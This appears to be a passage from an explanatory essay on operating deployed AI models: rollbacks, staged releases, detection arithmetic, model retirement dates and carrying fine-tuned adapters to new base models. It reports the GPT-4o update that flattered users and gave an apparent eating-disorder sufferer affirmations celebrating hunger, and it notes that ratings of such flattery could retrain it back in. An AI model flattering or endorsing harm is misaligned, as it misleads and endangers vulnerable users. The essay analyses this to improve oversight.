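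If a system has two versions of each of four parts, such as its weights, prompt, threshold and document collection, they can combine in 16 ways, and the operator has probably tested only two. The operator should therefore save and restore all the parts together. The GPT-4o case shows how easily they can become mismatched, since OpenAI wrote the new prompt to compensate for weights it then withdrew. OpenAI didn't say in its accounts which prompt it used with the restored model.

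### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not help users who had already followed the updated version's advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them. Nobody knows how many people had similar conversations in earnest. An operator that keeps records could at least contact the users most likely to have been harmed, but OpenAI does not mention doing so in either of its accounts of the incident.

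Agents act on other systems, so their effects go beyond the advice they give. If a faulty support agent has issued 400 refunds, its operator needs a list of them and a way to reclaim the money. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. It helps to have the agent prepare these actions and wait for approval, at least during the first days of a new version.

The faulty version's logs also remained after OpenAI withdrew it. People may have given a thumbs-up to thousands of flattering replies in those few days, and a reward model trained on these ratings would again score flattery highly. Anything ChatGPT stored in its memory then could also affect later conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded this data. An operator can easily exclude such data if it labels every log entry with the version that produced it. Similarly, a hospital needs to mark the patients whose care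 an alert changed.

### How many people meet a fault before anyone stops it

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. How much it helps depends on how the operator finds out about a fault. Suppose a share *r* of affected users complain, and the operator needs *k* complaints to recognise a pattern. If the fault affects *m* people a day at the current stage, and withdrawing the version takes *d* days, the total number affected is about

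*k*/*r* + *md*

The stage's size affects only the second term. A smaller release produces fewer complaints a day, so the operator takes longer to collect enough of them.

This example assumes a service with 100 million daily users and a fault that affects 1% of those on the new version each day. One in 1,000 affected users complains, and the operator needs 500 complaints before it rolls back the update. The rollback takes a day at full exposure. Someone affected on two days counts twice.

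| Method | Affected before detection | Affected during the rollback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, wait for complaints | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Release to 1%, 10% and 50% on successive days, wait for complaints | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Release to 1%, grade a sample after one day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

If complaints are the only signal, the staged release spares a third of the people, because the fault goes unnoticed until the third day. Grading works far better, because among 3,000 randomly chosen users of the new version, about 30 would have encountered the fault on the first day, which is enough to notice if the old version hardly ever has it.

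A quick prompt change can also help while a rollback is under way. In the first row, a new prompt that took an hour to introduce and then prevented 80% of cases would cut the number affected during the rollback from a million to about 230,000. This supports using a fast, imprecise control first and a slow, exact one afterwards, as OpenAI did.

An operator can also set an automatic trigger, a rule that returns users to the old version when some measure crosses a limit. If the rule covers many measures, the limits have to be set so that false alarms are very rare. Checking 20 measures every hour makes 480 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the system will roll back a good version about five times a day. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will do so about once every three weeks.

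Neither method would necessarily have caught the GPT-4o fault. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first stage, and its results were good. A trigger based on thumbs-down ratings might never have fired, because people were rating the flattery well. The replay method OpenAI later developed would have had a better chance, because it includes a search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. OpenAI's immediate remedies included adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an early test for volunteers. Medical device makers in the United States can agree rules of this sort with the regulator before they make a change, but OpenAI was not accountable to any outside body for its rules.

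### When the supplier retires the old model

OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it owned the old weights and could still run them. Its customers can't be sure of being able to do the same. According to OpenAI's developer retirement schedule as of November 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop accepting requests through its standard interface on 14 January 2027, as will customers' fine-tuned versions of them. The listed notice date is 14 October 2026, three months earlier, although OpenAI's stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less.

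OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Prompts stored with OpenAI are due to stop working on 30 November 2026, so customers need to move them into their own software.

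A company with a tuned GPT-4o model can therefore still go back to it if it moves to the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, in November and has problems in the first week, but not if it waits until 13 January to move. Either way, it can't count on retraining the replacement through the same service. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. Otherwise, the company can rely on prompts and retrieval, or tune an open model and keep the weights itself.

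A replacement model may well be better on average and still fail on requests that the old model handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted such losses when models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced losses of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Moving from 3.7 to 3.8 produced losses of 2.3% with the first prompt, so the risk varies between upgrades. *Alteron* (2026), a small pilot study of updates to text classifiers, flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. It classed 11 as serious enough to block a release, and some appeared in versions whose overall accuracy had improved.

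### Moving a tuned model to a new base

An operator that holds its own adapter could try attaching it to the new base model. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReLoRA* by continuing the pretraining of LLaMA 3.1-8B on biomedical papers, then shopping reviews, computer science papers and news. An adapter made for the original model did worse on each later version than on the original, though better than no adapter. The alternative is to retrain, but at four hours of GPU time per adapter, a provider with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 GPU hours for every new base model.

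Xu and colleagues instead build a starting point for retraining from the old adapter and the change in the base model:

starting point = α × change in base model + β × old adapter

Accuracy on a news-sorting task was 35.6% with α and β both set to 1, and 77.2% with α = 0.6 and β = 1.9. The full method reportedly gets an adapter ready for use up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives tested. It requires the weights of both base models, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

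It also needs the two models to have matching parts. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers than Qwen3, a different kind of layer in most positions, and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000, so a Qwen3 adapter won't load on it. Even when an adapter loads, it can perform poorly. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained personal adapters to predict how each of 19 people would tag films. When they copied the adapters to a retrained version of the same model, average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

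The remedy uses the old tuned model as a teacher. The phone runs it once over stored film descriptions and records the probability it gives to each of 15 tags. The phone then unloads the old model and trains an adapter on the new one to produce similar probabilities, without needing the users' original tags. In three upgrades, this method kept accuracy at its earlier level and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the original tags. On one phone, moving to a model with 4 billion parameters took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

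Tagging films is an easy case because there are only 15 possible answers. For writing headlines, retraining on the users' own headlines still worked better than the same method. An operator should therefore keep its corrected examples as well as its adapters, because the examples work with any base model.

To train a new model on the old one's answers, a company that rents its model would also have to record them before the shutdown date and check that the supplier's terms allow this use. It should have someone review the answers before training, because the new model will learn the old one's faults along with its skills, and a copy of the April GPT-4o trained this way would probably flatter people too.
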